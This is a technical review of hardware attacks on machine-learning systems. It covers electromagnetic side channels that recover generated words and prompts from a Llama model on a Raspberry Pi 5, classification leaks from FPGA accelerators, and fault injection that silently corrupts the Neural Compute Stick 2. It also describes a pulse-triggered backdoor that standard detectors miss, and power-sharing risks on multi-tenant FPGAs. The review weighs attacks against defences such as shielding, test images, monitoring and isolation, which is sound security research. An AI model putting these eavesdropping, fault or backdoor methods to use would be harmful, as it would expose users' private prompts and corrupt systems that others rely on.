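This step leaks because the processor multiplies the same matrix in the same order for every token. Only the hidden state changes, so it accounts for most of the difference between traces. The multiplication is also long, at about 22.5 milliseconds in the experiment, and easy to find. On the oscilloscope, the researchers could see when the model processed the prompt and when it generated each token, and at higher resolution they could make out the model's 16 layers.

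They located the leak more precisely by hiding parts of the recordings and measuring how much accuracy fell. Most of the useful signal was in the middle third of the projection, when the processor was doing the multiplications, and at frequencies below 150 MHz.

### Recognising a word and estimating a hidden state

The simpler attack identifies a word from a fixed list. Alhalawani and colleagues picked 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression", and recorded 2,415 traces for each. They converted every trace into a spectrogram, an image that shows the strength of each frequency over time, and trained an image-recognition network on these images. It identified the word from a single new trace 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Networks that used the raw traces scored only 5% to 7%, even when they had over a billion parameters.

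A classifier like this always outputs one of its 50 words, even if the model has written something else, but it can still reveal the topic. In tests, it was often as confident on medical words outside the list as on words in the list, and less confident on random words. An eavesdropper might learn that someone was asking about their health, but not which illness they had.

The more ambitious attack uses a neural network to predict all 2,048 values of the hidden state from the spectrogram. Because Llama's weights are public, the attacker can then multiply the prediction by the output matrix W to rank every token in the vocabulary. For the 50 profiled words, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time.

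That figure is less general than it seems because all 120,750 traces came from one prompt in which only the keyword changed. The model computes the same hidden state whenever it receives the same text, so the network had only 50 different hidden states to learn, a task much like choosing among 50 words.

Words absent from the network's training data are a better test. For 25 such words, the correct token was among the top 100 guesses in 67% of cases, with a median rank of 54. Random guessing would put it there less than 0.1% of the time, so the trace does carry information about these words. But the correct word was never in the top five. An earlier version of the attack put it in the top five 7.3% of the time but in the top 100 only 28.2% of the time. Incorrect guesses can also be informative. In another version, the guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient". An attacker might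 narrow the list by checking which candidates fit the surrounding words, but the researchers did not try this.

### Rebuilding the prompt

The hidden state depends on everything the model has read, so it also contains information about the user's prompt. Alhalawani and colleagues trained a second language model to turn hidden states back into prompts. Training needed no measurements, because they could run 2.7 million prompts through the public model in software and save the hidden states. They then gave the trained model hidden states estimated from traces.

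The reconstructed prompt contained the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests, though the wording was usually different. For example, a prompt asking Llama to say "hello coping" and nothing else was reconstructed as an instruction to write "hello coping" once, with no extra words. Some failures were close, such as "influen" for "influenza", while others changed the meaning, such as "sleep" for "sadness".

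Every prompt in this test had the same form and asked the model to repeat a secret keyword. The keyword was therefore also the next word the model would write, which the token attack could already recover. The test does not show that an attacker could recover a fact that appears only in the prompt, such as a patient's age or a relative's name. It also did not include the long, varied questions that people ask a medical assistant. The reconstruction model had trained on many prompts of that kind, but with exact hidden states from software rather than noisy estimates from traces.

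### What an attacker would need, and what only helped the experiment

| | In the experiment | For a real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Under the bare board, directly over the processor | Necessary for the published attack |
| Reference device | Training and test traces came from one collection | Necessary, and accuracy on a different board is unknown |
| Labelled traces | 120,750 for 50 words | Fewer would do: 250 per word gave 89.0% |
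| Knowledge of the model | Known, with public weights | Necessary for ranking the full vocabulary |
| Trigger | The researchers' own program signalled when to record | Replaceable, if the attacker can find the projection in the trace |
| Clock | Fixed at 1,500 MHz | Helpful, but not under a passive attacker's control |
| Reply | "Hello" followed by one keyword | Helpful, because real replies are longer and more varied |

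The attacker collects nearly all of the traces on their own device, so the number required matters less than it first appears. Recognising 50 words with 89.0% accuracy takes 12,500 traces. Estimating hidden states takes more. The correct token never ranked first with 250 traces per word, but it ranked first 64.6% of the time with 500.

The trigger should be fairly easy to replace. Researchers who attack encryption have the same problem, and *Virtual Triggering* (2022) describes how to separate the operations in a recording without any signal from the victim. *Hound* (2024) uses a neural network to locate them even when the clock frequency changes. A language model's steps are long and visible to the naked eye. The spectrograms were coarse, with 256 columns covering 22.5 milliseconds, so an alignment error of a few microseconds should make little difference.

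A changing clock is harder for an attacker to handle because it stretches and compresses the trace. *The Impact of Run-Time Variability on Side-Channel Attacks Targeting FPGAs* (2024) reports that changing the frequency is the most effective way to misalign traces, and that a wider range of frequencies gives more protection. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest that more specialised measuring equipment could deal with this. An attacker might also have to profile the device at several clock speeds, which would multiply the number of traces needed.

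The two-word reply showed the researchers where to look and kept the preceding text constant, so only the keyword changed. The researchers also compared hidden states from 17 different prompts, using a scale on which 1 means two states point in the same direction. The same word after different prompts averaged 0.82, and different words after the same prompt averaged 0.71, so the word matters more than the prompt, but not by much. This comparison used hidden states rather than traces, so it does not show how accurately the attack would read words from traces after an unfamiliar prompt.

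The reference device is probably the largest gap in the evidence. Two boards of the same type differ slightly, and a network can learn the quirks of the one it trained on. Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026), in *s-MDM*, measured this with encryption keys on four nominally identical microcontroller boards. A network trained on one board succeeded in only 16% of attempts on another. With two training boards it recovered the key after 586 traces, and with three it needed 109. An attacker can buy three Raspberry Pis, so this problem is cheap to solve, at least for encryption keys. But an encryption attack can combine hundreds of traces that depend on the same key, while a user's question may produce only one.

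The probe's position causes a similar problem. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on measurements from a laboratory in one country and attacked a chip in another, again with encryption as the target. Some leakage remained detectable, but performance dropped significantly. When trained at only the best spot, the network found significant leakage on the other chip at just one point of a half-millimetre grid. Training on many positions made the attack much more tolerant of changes in probe position, so the second laboratory could place its probe by eye, using a photograph.

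### Private attributes and input classes on accelerators

Before the Raspberry Pi 5 study, *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) argued that an eavesdropper rarely needs the exact input. The paper's attack, ScaAR, predicts one attribute of the input, such as the type of object in a photograph. The attacker needs a similar device for profiling, but not the model's weights or the accelerator's design.

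The emissions of a real accelerator can reveal something about a user's input. ScaAR was tested on an AMD ZCU104 FPGA board configured with AMD's closed-source neural-network accelerator, using one trace per image and the accelerator's own emissions as the trigger. When the accelerator ran ResNet-18, ScaAR identified which of ten classes a photograph belonged to 89.4% of the time. With SqueezeNet, a smaller network meant for edge devices, and more detailed photographs, it was right 64.5% of the time.

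ScaAR was also 96.3% accurate on a Raspberry Pi 3, where the network under attack ran on the CPU. This is surprisingly high, because that network classified only 72.4% of such photographs correctly. Emissions depend on the whole image, so ScaAR could in principle outperform the network. But if the researchers recorded the photographs class by class, gradual changes in temperature or background noise could also have helped ScaAR tell the classes apart. On the FPGA, ScaAR failed in a control with an untrained network, which suggests that the leak there came from the trained network's calculations. The researchers report no such control for the Pi.

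Removing the probe from the FPGA board and remounting it, as an attacker would when setting up the equipment again, lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 80.0%. This small drop favours an attacker, but the test used the same board, and the task was recognising handwritten digits, which is easier than recognising photographs.

*Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks* (Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues, 2026, presented at DATE) used the same FPGA board with FINN, an open-source tool that builds a custom circuit for each network. The attack picked the right class out of ten in 40.1% of cases, and aligning the traces raised this to 43.8%. Both results are well above the 10% expected from guessing, but an eavesdropper would still be wrong more often than right.

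FINN lets designers choose how much of the work the circuit does at once. With more "folding", a smaller number of arithmetic units does the same work over more clock cycles. The researchers compared three versions of the same network:

| Folding | Correct class identified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| High | 26.6% | 241 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |

More parallel designs leaked more, even though parallelism makes a single weight harder to recover. An attacker who wants to know the subject of an image can use the combined signal from all the units, which was stronger in those designs. High folding, which reduces parallelism, therefore gives some protection, but it makes the circuit 13 times slower than the low-folding version.

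An attacker who knows the network but not the circuit would have trouble. The researchers built the same network in four ways, using different FPGA components for storage and arithmetic. When they trained the attack on one version and tried it on another, accuracy was usually around 10%, the same as guessing, and never much above 15%. A separate classifier could tell the four versions apart perfectly, so an attacker could use one to choose the attack trained on the right version. They would still need a copy of that circuit to train on, which would be easy to get if the manufacturer sells it in a product but not if it is a one-off design.

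In *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a recognisable MRI scan from the supply current of a chip that does its multiplications inside the memory, using analog voltages. The chip processes one bit of each pixel at a time, and its supply current depends on how many of the input bits are ones. They combined the eight readings for each position to rebuild the image. The result scored 0.71 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.92 for a reconstruction from the true bit counts. The attack needs no profiling, but it does require some knowledge of how the chip works and measurements of the current at its supply pins.

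### Proximity and possession

An attacker who possesses a device can open it, modify it, restart it and choose its inputs for as long as they like, while one who is only briefly nearby can do no more than place a sensor near the device as it runs normally. Stealing weights from a Jetson board requires possession of the board, because the attacker needs days of measurements with the heatsink off.

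Stealing a device gives an attacker weeks to measure it, but this is less useful for recovering another person's prompts because the owner is no longer typing into it. The attacker has to be nearby while the owner is using the device and must leave it working. The longest part of the attack, profiling, happens elsewhere on a device the attacker has bought. For ScaAR, profiling took between 2 and 30 hours, while the attack used one trace per image.

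"Proximity" can also mean very different distances. Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker hiding an antenna near a locked phone, but their experiments used a small probe beside a capacitor on the back of a bare circuit board. The probe in the Raspberry Pi 5 study was also right against the board. Neither study tested the attack through a closed case or from across a table. An attacker might instead open the device, hide a probe inside and come back for the recordings. They would need the device for a few minutes, and then a way to record hundreds of millions of samples per second without the owner noticing.

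At greater distances, researchers have recovered less detail. In the Kraken experiments on an unmodified RTX 4090 graphics card, Horvath and colleagues could use the card's emissions to count the tokens that Llama 3.2 1B generated. They also found a statistical difference between the emissions for fixed and random inputs, but they needed 50,000 traces and repeated each input 32 times in a batch. They recovered no words. Another team recovered model architectures, not user input, from GPU emissions at long range, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*.

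The attacker's distance also determines which defences work. Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would stop the leak to a distant antenna, but that it is harder to keep emissions from someone with unrestricted access to the device. A shielded case may be enough for a device that its owner keeps in sight, but a device in a clinic's waiting room needs a case that visitors cannot open or tamper with unnoticed.

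## Causing wrong answers in an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 with electromagnetic pulses

Someone holding a device can also use a probe to disturb its chip. A small coil above the chip sends out a short, strong magnetic pulse, which induces a voltage in the chip's wiring:

V = −ΔΦ/Δt

Here Φ is the magnetic flux through a loop of wire, so a more abrupt pulse induces a larger voltage. Using such pulses to disturb a chip is called electromagnetic fault injection. Like a drop in the supply voltage, the induced voltage can make the chip record wrong values.

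Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an introduction to fault injection, estimate that the equipment costs between $4,000 and more than $10,000. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really* gives a lower figure, reporting that injection devices often cost less than $1,000. Disturbing the supply voltage or clock is cheaper but affects the whole chip, while a laser can flip a single bit but requires opening the chip's package. All these methods need someone at the device, unlike faults that a co-tenant causes by drawing power or that a program causes by flipping bits in memory.

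In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used electromagnetic pulses and lasers to make a microcontroller skip single instructions, which was enough to change a network's answer. Later experiments targeted a commercial accelerator.

### One pulse, four outcomes

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB accelerator. A computer sends it a model once, then sends images and receives scores for each. Intel publishes no interface for inspecting what happens inside the stick.

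In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025), Bhasin, Jap and colleagues showed that bursts of pulses could make the stick misread handwritten digits. They made 10 million injections to find settings that worked. When they reused those settings, 21% of injections caused a wrong answer, 32% caused a system error and 47% had no useful effect.

In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) used single pulses and larger networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11), which sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They removed the stick's plastic case but left the chip's package closed. In about 16,000 trials, a search program moved the coil over the package, concentrating on settings that had already caused errors. It found two hotspots about 7 mm apart where pulses corrupted answers. Pulses between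 them mostly crashed the stick.

The researchers then fixed the coil over one hotspot and ran 1,536 more trials. In each trial, the stick classified 512 photographs, and the researchers fired one pulse either one second before it started or one second after.

| Network | Pulse | No change | Minor change in accuracy | Lasting collapse | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
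| ResNet-50 | During | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | During | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Before | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Before | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | Before | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

In a lasting collapse, accuracy fell from 71–78% to below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. This happened after 18% to 31% of pulses, depending on the network and timing. A minor change moved accuracy by 1 to 50 percentage points.

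The 18% to 31% range applies only at a hotspot the researchers had already found. When they fired pulses at 2,750 random positions before the stick started work, only three caused a clear collapse.

All the results come from one stick, and the researchers did not run an equally long test without pulses to see whether collapses happen on their own. Spontaneous collapses seem unlikely to explain the results, because the observed collapses clustered at particular places on the chip. In a smaller test at another fixed position, 10 of 64 pulses caused a collapse on each of two days.

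### Why a silent fault is worse than a crash

A crash is easy to notice because the computer stops receiving answers. The computer can then restart the stick, as it did automatically throughout Kučerák and colleagues' experiments. During a collapse, the stick keeps returning answers in the normal format and reports no error. If the stick guides a robot or an inspection line, the rest of the system acts on those answers.

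The errors persist because the stick keeps one copy of the model and uses it for every image. Processing the next image overwrites a corrupted intermediate result, but the stick keeps using a corrupted weight, instruction or setting. The researchers could not tell which of these had changed. But pulses fired before the stick started work also caused collapses, so at least some of them must have damaged stored data. A system that checks its model only at loading would miss this damage.

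How much harm one wrong bit does depends partly on how the chip stores numbers. A 32-bit floating-point weight has the value

v = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

where s is the sign, e the exponent and m the fraction. For a weight of 0.5, e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first bit makes it 254, and the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer weight can never leave the range from −128 to 127, whichever bits flip.

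In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held a model's weights. Floating-point models lost almost all their accuracy after one pulse, but VGG-11 with 8-bit weights still classified about 70% of images correctly.

Radiation can cause the same kind of silent failure. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put an FPGA board in a proton beam while it classified a set of ten images. In one run, the board gave 61 correct answers and then output "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the images showed a bird. The program was still running, the answers arrived on time, and the system log and power readings looked normal.

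### What an attacker would still need

Kučerák and colleagues present their work as a reliability study to help engineers plan for electrical disturbances and radiation. They note that the results also show what someone with physical access and low-cost equipment could do, but they do not develop a threat model or demonstrate an attack.

An attacker would have to take off the case, hold the coil almost against the chip and know where to aim. They could map a stick of their own in advance, but nobody has tested whether the hotspots are in the same places on a second stick. With a working map, the attack itself could be very short, unlike weight theft from a Jetson board.

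A pulse can cause a collapse even while the stick is idle, so precise timing is unnecessary. Disturbing one particular layer would require much better timing than the researchers had, since their software controlled the pulse only to within milliseconds.

The attacker also cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives. The researchers recorded the full outputs for 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of them, the network gave the same class for every image, but that class varied between collapses even with the same pulse settings. In the other 10, the answers covered about 350 classes, compared with about 640 normally. This would be enough to make a security camera useless, but would not let the attacker make it recognise an intruder as an employee.

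Repeated pulses would raise the chance of a collapse, but also of a crash that someone might notice. If an attacker kept firing pulses during operation until the stick either collapsed or crashed, and each pulse had the same odds as in the table, a collapse would come first about 62% of the time for ResNet-50, but only 32% of the time for VGG-11.

### Activating a backdoor with a fault

An attacker who has altered the model beforehand can control which wrong answer it gives. A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a model and that stays inactive until a particular signal appears, usually a pattern in the input. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used a physical fault as the signal.

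The researchers first practised on a microcontroller board to find a pulse that reliably changed one byte of the network's intermediate results to a known value. They then built a model that gives a chosen answer whenever that value appears in that place, but works normally without a pulse. They did this either by adding doctored examples to the training data or by editing the weights of a finished model.

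In one test on handwritten digits, 13% of pulses produced the required value, and the median number of attempts before the first success was six. Every time the value appeared, the network gave the chosen answer. Across the electromagnetic tests, 6% to 34% of pulses succeeded. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage worked almost every time in tests on intermediate results, but those tests used a different board with a slower clock.

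| | Random corruption | Fault-activated backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Neural Compute Stick 2 | ARM Cortex-M4 microcontrollers |
| Access | The device, with its case off | The model before deployment, then the device while it is running |
| Knowledge | Where the chip is sensitive | The model, the chip and the exact effect of a fault |
| Preparation | About 16,000 search trials on the same stick | Tests on a copy of the board, then planting the backdoor |
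| Equipment | Pulse generator, coil and positioning stage | Similar, or equipment for disturbing the supply voltage |
| Result | Lasting errors after 18% to 31% of pulses, with no choice of answer | A chosen answer after 6% to 34% of electromagnetic pulses |

This attack assumes that the attacker can tamper with the supply chain, for example by contributing training data or altering a model before someone installs it. They must also be next to the device later, when they want the wrong answer. Someone who can tamper with the supply chain could instead plant an ordinary backdoor and activate it with, say, a sticker on a road sign.

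Using a fault makes the backdoor harder to find. Hommes and colleagues tried four standard backdoor detectors, most of which look for suspicious inputs. On the digit network, all four found a backdoor that responded to a changed pixel, but only one found a backdoor in the second layer. On a network for small colour photographs, three found the pixel version and none found the second-layer version. Editing the weights directly may leave a clue, because the digit model made this way was 97.4% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the one trained on doctored data.

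The researchers also added a trigger signal to the device's code. They expect the attack to be harder but still feasible without one.

### Test images and monitoring

A computer can check the stick by occasionally sending it an image whose correct output it already knows. Kučerák and colleagues propose this but did not measure how well it works. Their data suggest that a few images would catch most collapses. In the collapses where answers stayed spread over many classes, about 23% of answers still matched those of the healthy model. If each test image independently has that chance of passing, the probability that k images all pass is

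P = 0.23^k

For five images, this is about 0.06%. The results for different images are probably correlated, so the true figure would be higher. Minor errors are much harder to catch. The smallest one the researchers counted changed accuracy by about five images in 512, so one test image might reveal such an error only about 1% of the time.

Wrong answers can also accumulate between checks. A camera that classifies 30 images a second and runs a check every minute could give 1,800 wrong answers before anyone notices.

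Choosing test images carefully helps more than adding many more. In *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (2019), 20 selected images exercised up to 82% of a network's parameters, and increasing the number to 10,000 added only four percentage points. *VerIDeep* (2018) checks models hosted by a cloud provider, using images optimised so that small changes to the weights alter the output as much as possible. Neither paper tested physical faults.

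Continuous monitoring avoids the wait between checks. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a small circuit that tracks eight statistics, such as the model's confidence and the largest value in one of its layers, and flags any that leave their normal range. In simulations with random bit flips, it flagged 66.5% to 100% of inferences when the damage reduced accuracy substantially, and about 1% when the damage was harmless. If two flags in any three inferences raise an alarm, and the flags are independent, the circuit would catch even the weakest harmful case within twelve inferences with 99% probability. Some of the statistics come from inside the network, which the Neural Compute Stick does not expose.

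Another approach, used in *SANAI* (2026), is to embed an error-detecting code in the weights themselves. One version detects any single flipped bit, while another misses flipped signs and many small changes. Intel's OpenVINO software cannot currently read weights back from the stick, so checking them there would require modified firmware.

### Redundancy and reloading

Running the same image twice on one stick does not help after a collapse, because both runs use the same damaged model. Kučerák and colleagues suggest using two accelerators to detect disagreement or three to take a majority vote. They tested neither arrangement, and each extra accelerator adds cost.

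Repeating a calculation on one chip can catch a temporary fault. Hommes and colleagues protected the step that copies an input by reading each value twice, combining it with different random numbers and comparing the results. In 500 attempts with single pulses, the check raised an alarm 21.4% of the time and no fault succeeded undetected. Two well-timed pulses could defeat the check, but the researchers could not test this because their equipment recharged too slowly. Protecting a multiplication in the same way takes ten instructions instead of one.

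Reloading the model restored normal accuracy after every collapse that Kučerák and colleagues observed. Scheduled reloads would limit how long an undetected collapse lasts, but an attacker who still had the device could fire another pulse. Recovery may also be less reliable on other hardware. Memon and colleagues reloaded their accelerator after the 39 wrong answers, but the next run failed to finish, so they could not tell whether reloading had cleared the fault.

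Reloading the model does not remove a backdoor if the stored copy already contains it. Test images do not reveal it either, unless someone happens to cause the right fault during the test. A second device running the same model would probably expose the attack by giving a different answer, unless the attacker disturbed both devices.

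## Who shares an FPGA, and what a tenant may load

Unlike an attacker with a pulse generator, a tenant on a shared FPGA could measure or disturb a neighbour's circuit without physical access to the device, but only if the chip's operator runs both circuits at the same time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a useful case for judging how likely such sharing is, because it rents FPGAs to the public and publishes detailed rules about what customers may load.

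### The provider's part of the chip and the customer's

AWS rents out FPGAs as part of an "instance", a virtual server with its own share of processors and memory. Its current FPGA instances, called F2, have one, two or eight FPGAs, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances*. AWS divides each chip into two partitions. It keeps one, the shell, which connects the chip to the server and handles management tasks. The customer's design goes into the other and can use 88% of the chip's resources.

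Partial reconfiguration can replace the customer's circuit without stopping the shell. A full bitstream rewrites all the chip's configuration memory, while a partial bitstream rewrites only the part that controls one region. AWS loaded customers' designs this way on F1, its first line of FPGA instances.

An operator could use the same method to host several tenants by marking out more than one customer region and loading each tenant's circuit separately. Coyote, a framework for running applications on FPGAs, already supports this by dividing a chip into "virtual FPGAs" that share the circuitry for moving data. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar layout, in which one shell gives all tenants access to memory, the network and the server.

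Dividing an FPGA among tenants is harder than dividing a processor's time. Zeitouni and colleagues explain that memory blocks and arithmetic units are spread unevenly across the chip, so a circuit compiled for one region may not work in another. Each tenant also has to stay inside its own region, because a tenant that could configure the chip's wiring freely might tap wires that carry a neighbour's data. The loading step can also be a target, as *FLARE* (2025) shows with a fault attack on partial reconfiguration.

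### Sharing over time, sharing a chip and sharing a server

People use "multi-tenant" for several arrangements, and the risks differ greatly.

| Arrangement | What the customers share | What could leak | Offered by AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer after another | The same chip at different times | Data left in memory, or leftover heat | Yes |
| Several customers on one chip at once | The chip's power supply and shell | Information about a computation while it runs | No |
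| Separate chips in one server | The server's power supply | Faint changes in the load | Probably |

When customers use a chip one after another, the operator can remove most of the risk by wiping it between customers. AWS said it cleared the F1 chips and their attached memory before reusing them. F2 customers can also clear the chip and memory themselves with a command that AWS's *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools* describes. Wiping does not cool the chip, so the next customer might in principle detect from its heat how hard it had been working, but this would reveal much less than leftover data.

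Customers may share F2 servers. In the F2 product list, the smallest instance has exactly one-eighth of the largest one's FPGAs, processors, memory and network bandwidth, which is consistent with AWS splitting one large server among up to eight customers. Each customer would still have a whole FPGA, but they could all share some of the power supply.

That leaves a much weaker connection than a shared chip does. A cooperating sender managed six bits per second between boards with a common power supply unit. At that rate, sending one uncompressed 224 × 224 pixel colour image would take more than two days. Someone spying on an unwilling victim would probably get data much more slowly.

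### What AWS offers now

Etim, Erol and Szefer wrote in 2026 that each F1 and F2 FPGA is assigned to one customer at a time. AWS's own documents support this. AWS's *Developer Preview*, which announced F1 in late 2016, said that the FPGAs "are dedicated to the instance". The F2 documents support the claim less directly. The management software lists only whole FPGAs, one for the smallest instance and eight for the largest, and each chip has a single customer partition.

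Etim and colleagues count F1 among current services, but AWS had set December 20, 2025 as its retirement date. F2 remains, and by November 2025 it was available in eight regions, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available* (2025).

When Zeitouni and colleagues surveyed other providers in 2020, Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Telekom also appeared to give each FPGA to one customer for the whole rental period. Microsoft used FPGAs to speed up its own services, such as Bing, so its users never loaded circuits onto them.

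An AWS customer could still share an FPGA among several of its own clients by merging their circuits into one design. The customer would have to reload the whole design whenever one client changed its circuit, because AWS bans the components that let a circuit reconfigure the chip from inside. This seems too awkward for a service with many unrelated users, but it could work for a few long-term clients.

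Edge boards differ from clouds because their small FPGAs often have little spare capacity to share. Etim and colleagues used the PYNQ-Z2, a small development board with an Arm processor and an FPGA on one chip. Their victim circuit, a lightweight design, computed only one filter of one layer, yet it took up about 16% of the chip's basic logic units and 46% of its memory blocks. Two complete image-recognition networks would probably be a tight fit.

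A larger edge FPGA could be worth sharing. For example, a telephone company that runs computers near its masts for several businesses would have the same reason as a cloud provider to use its chips fully. It would also have to consider attackers who can physically reach the hardware.

### Why the freedom to load any circuit matters

Zeitouni and colleagues trace most remote physical attacks on shared FPGAs to tenants sharing a power supply and being free to load any circuit. Removing either condition would stop or greatly weaken most of these attacks.

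The second condition sets FPGAs apart from GPUs, whose tenants have only the manufacturer's sensors. Built-in sensors are usually slow. The one on the Virtex UltraScale+ family, which includes the F2 chips, takes about 200,000 readings a second. An FPGA tenant can build a faster one. Etim and colleagues built a sensor circuit that took 50 million readings a second and used less than 7% of a small chip's logic.

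A power-wasting circuit also lets an FPGA tenant influence a neighbour's voltage much more finely than a GPU program can. The tenant decides how many elements switch, where they are on the chip and when they start, whereas a GPU program can only keep the existing arithmetic units busy.

Some providers avoid the problem by not letting customers load circuits. In this model, which Zeitouni and colleagues call acceleration as a service, the provider builds a set of accelerators and the customer chooses one and sends it data, so the customer cannot add a voltage sensor. This is a strong defence for a company that sells a service such as image recognition, but it is useless to customers who rent an FPGA to run their own designs.

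### What the provider checks

AWS lets customers write their own circuits, but it does not let them load a bitstream directly. AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide* and the company's other documents describe the process:

1. The customer compiles the design into a "design checkpoint", a file that contains the finished layout but is not yet a bitstream.
2. AWS checks the design and rejects it if it breaks certain rules.
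3. If it passes, AWS generates an encrypted and signed image, which can take hours.
4. The customer asks AWS to load the image, and never handles the bitstream.

AWS rejects any customer design that contains a combinational loop, a circuit in which the output of some logic feeds back into its own input without passing through a storage element. In most digital circuits, a clock sets the pace at which signals move from one storage element to the next. A combinational loop can instead switch as fast as its transistors allow, so it draws a lot of power for its size. Its speed also changes with the supply voltage, so it can serve as a voltage sensor.

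AWS also bans a list of special components, including the built-in voltage and temperature monitor. Its stated reason is to keep the platform stable and customers' work reliable, not to protect one customer from another. That fits a service in which each customer has a whole chip, but these checks might not be enough if AWS began to share chips.

The loop check detects a particular wiring pattern, but a circuit without that pattern can have a similar effect. Zeitouni and colleagues report that some oscillating circuits pass the check. Delay sensors are harder to recognise because they can use the same chains of logic as an ordinary adder. The delay of any logic depends on its voltage, so a sensor may differ from an adder only in how the tenant uses its output. A checker strict enough to reject every sensor would also reject many legitimate designs.

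Power-wasting circuits cause the same difficulty. A legitimate neural-network accelerator keeps thousands of arithmetic units busy, so heavy power use does not prove bad intent. AWS therefore limits total power as well as inspecting the design. On F1, its tools compared a design's estimated power with the customer's allowance. On F2, the system turns off the customer circuit's clocks if the circuit draws too much power.

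A limit on total power would only partly protect a co-tenant, because sudden changes in current also lower the voltage. The 10-ampere surge in the earlier example, which lowered the voltage by 20 millivolts, adds only 8 watts on a 0.8-volt rail. A tenant with a 50-watt limit could cause such surges without exceeding it. When a tenant did exceed its limit, the operator would have to turn off only that tenant's clocks, because turning off the whole chip's clocks would let any tenant stop its neighbours' work by drawing too much power.

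Checking a tenant's design also conflicts with keeping it secret. A tenant may want to encrypt its design so that even the provider cannot copy it, but then the provider cannot check it for malicious circuits. AWS avoids this conflict by generating the bitstream itself, so customers must trust it with their designs. Zeitouni and colleagues discuss a proposal for an independent authority to manage the encryption keys. They object that this only moves the trust from the provider to someone else, and that the provider still cannot tell whether the encrypted design is safe.

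### Separate voltage regions and supplies

The other approach is to let tenants load what they like but stop them from sharing a power supply. Zeitouni and colleagues say that placing tenants' circuits far apart prevents crosstalk, in which a signal on one wire affects the wire beside it, but does not stop leakage through the power network.

FPGAs have several power rails, but manufacturers usually assign them by function. One rail may feed the logic, another the memory blocks, and others the input and output pins. Two tenants who both use logic and memory therefore share both rails. To isolate the tenants, the manufacturer would have to divide the logic supply by area and give each tenant its own region.

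In a simple model, a victim's current I lowers the neighbour's voltage only through the resistance that they share:

V_neighbour = I·R_shared

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tenants on one chip share 0.8 milliohms of the supply path. If one draws an extra 10 amperes, the other's voltage falls by 8 millivolts. If each tenant instead has its own regulator, fed from a common 12-volt input, the extra 8 watts require only about 0.67 amperes at 12 volts. With a resistance of 5 milliohms in the shared input path, the input voltage falls by 3.3 millivolts. If the neighbour's regulator passes on 1% of this drop, the neighbour's voltage falls by 0.033 millivolts, 240 times less than without separate regulators.

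The number of measurements an eavesdropper needs grows roughly with the square of the reduction, so an attack would take almost 60,000 times as many. That would make most attacks impractical, but a patient attacker might still learn something if the victim repeats the same computation.

Published experiments suggest a smaller benefit from moving to another chip on the same board. In the key-recovery attacks that Zeitouni and colleagues compare, the attacker needed 500 times as many encrypted messages across two chips as on one. By the same square rule, the signal was about 22 times weaker. The experiments used different setups, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but the attacks show that separate chips can still share a power supply.

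Etim and colleagues point out that voltage regions could help an attacker who shares one with the victim, because the boundary would keep out electrical noise from other tenants. They did not test this. This risk suggests that each region should have only one tenant, which is expensive because every region would need its own regulator, capacitors and connections through the chip's package. The boundaries would also be permanent, so an operator could not resize regions to suit each tenant, although that flexibility is a large part of the appeal of sharing an FPGA.

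### Whether co-tenancy is a realistic assumption

Etim and colleagues say that their results describe "an anticipated multi-tenant future", not a service that anyone can rent today. They study it now because sharing may become common, and providers should understand the risks first. This argument is stronger for hardware than for software, because a provider cannot add a voltage region to a chip that is already in its servers. AWS announced F1 in 2016 and kept it until the end of 2025, so a mistake in the power design of a shared chip could last for nine years.

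Critics can reply that chip sharing between customers has been slow to arrive. Zeitouni and colleagues described growing interest in it in 2020, and Ahmed and colleagues expected it to expand in 2022. But when AWS released F2 in December 2024, it still assigned each chip to only one customer.

The experiments also tend to favour the attacker. Etim and colleagues ran the victim at 25 MHz, although they say typical cloud accelerators run at 100 to 300 MHz. They also amplified the victim's signal, and no other tenant or network layer was active. Even if a provider began to share chips, its customers could not judge their risk from these success rates.

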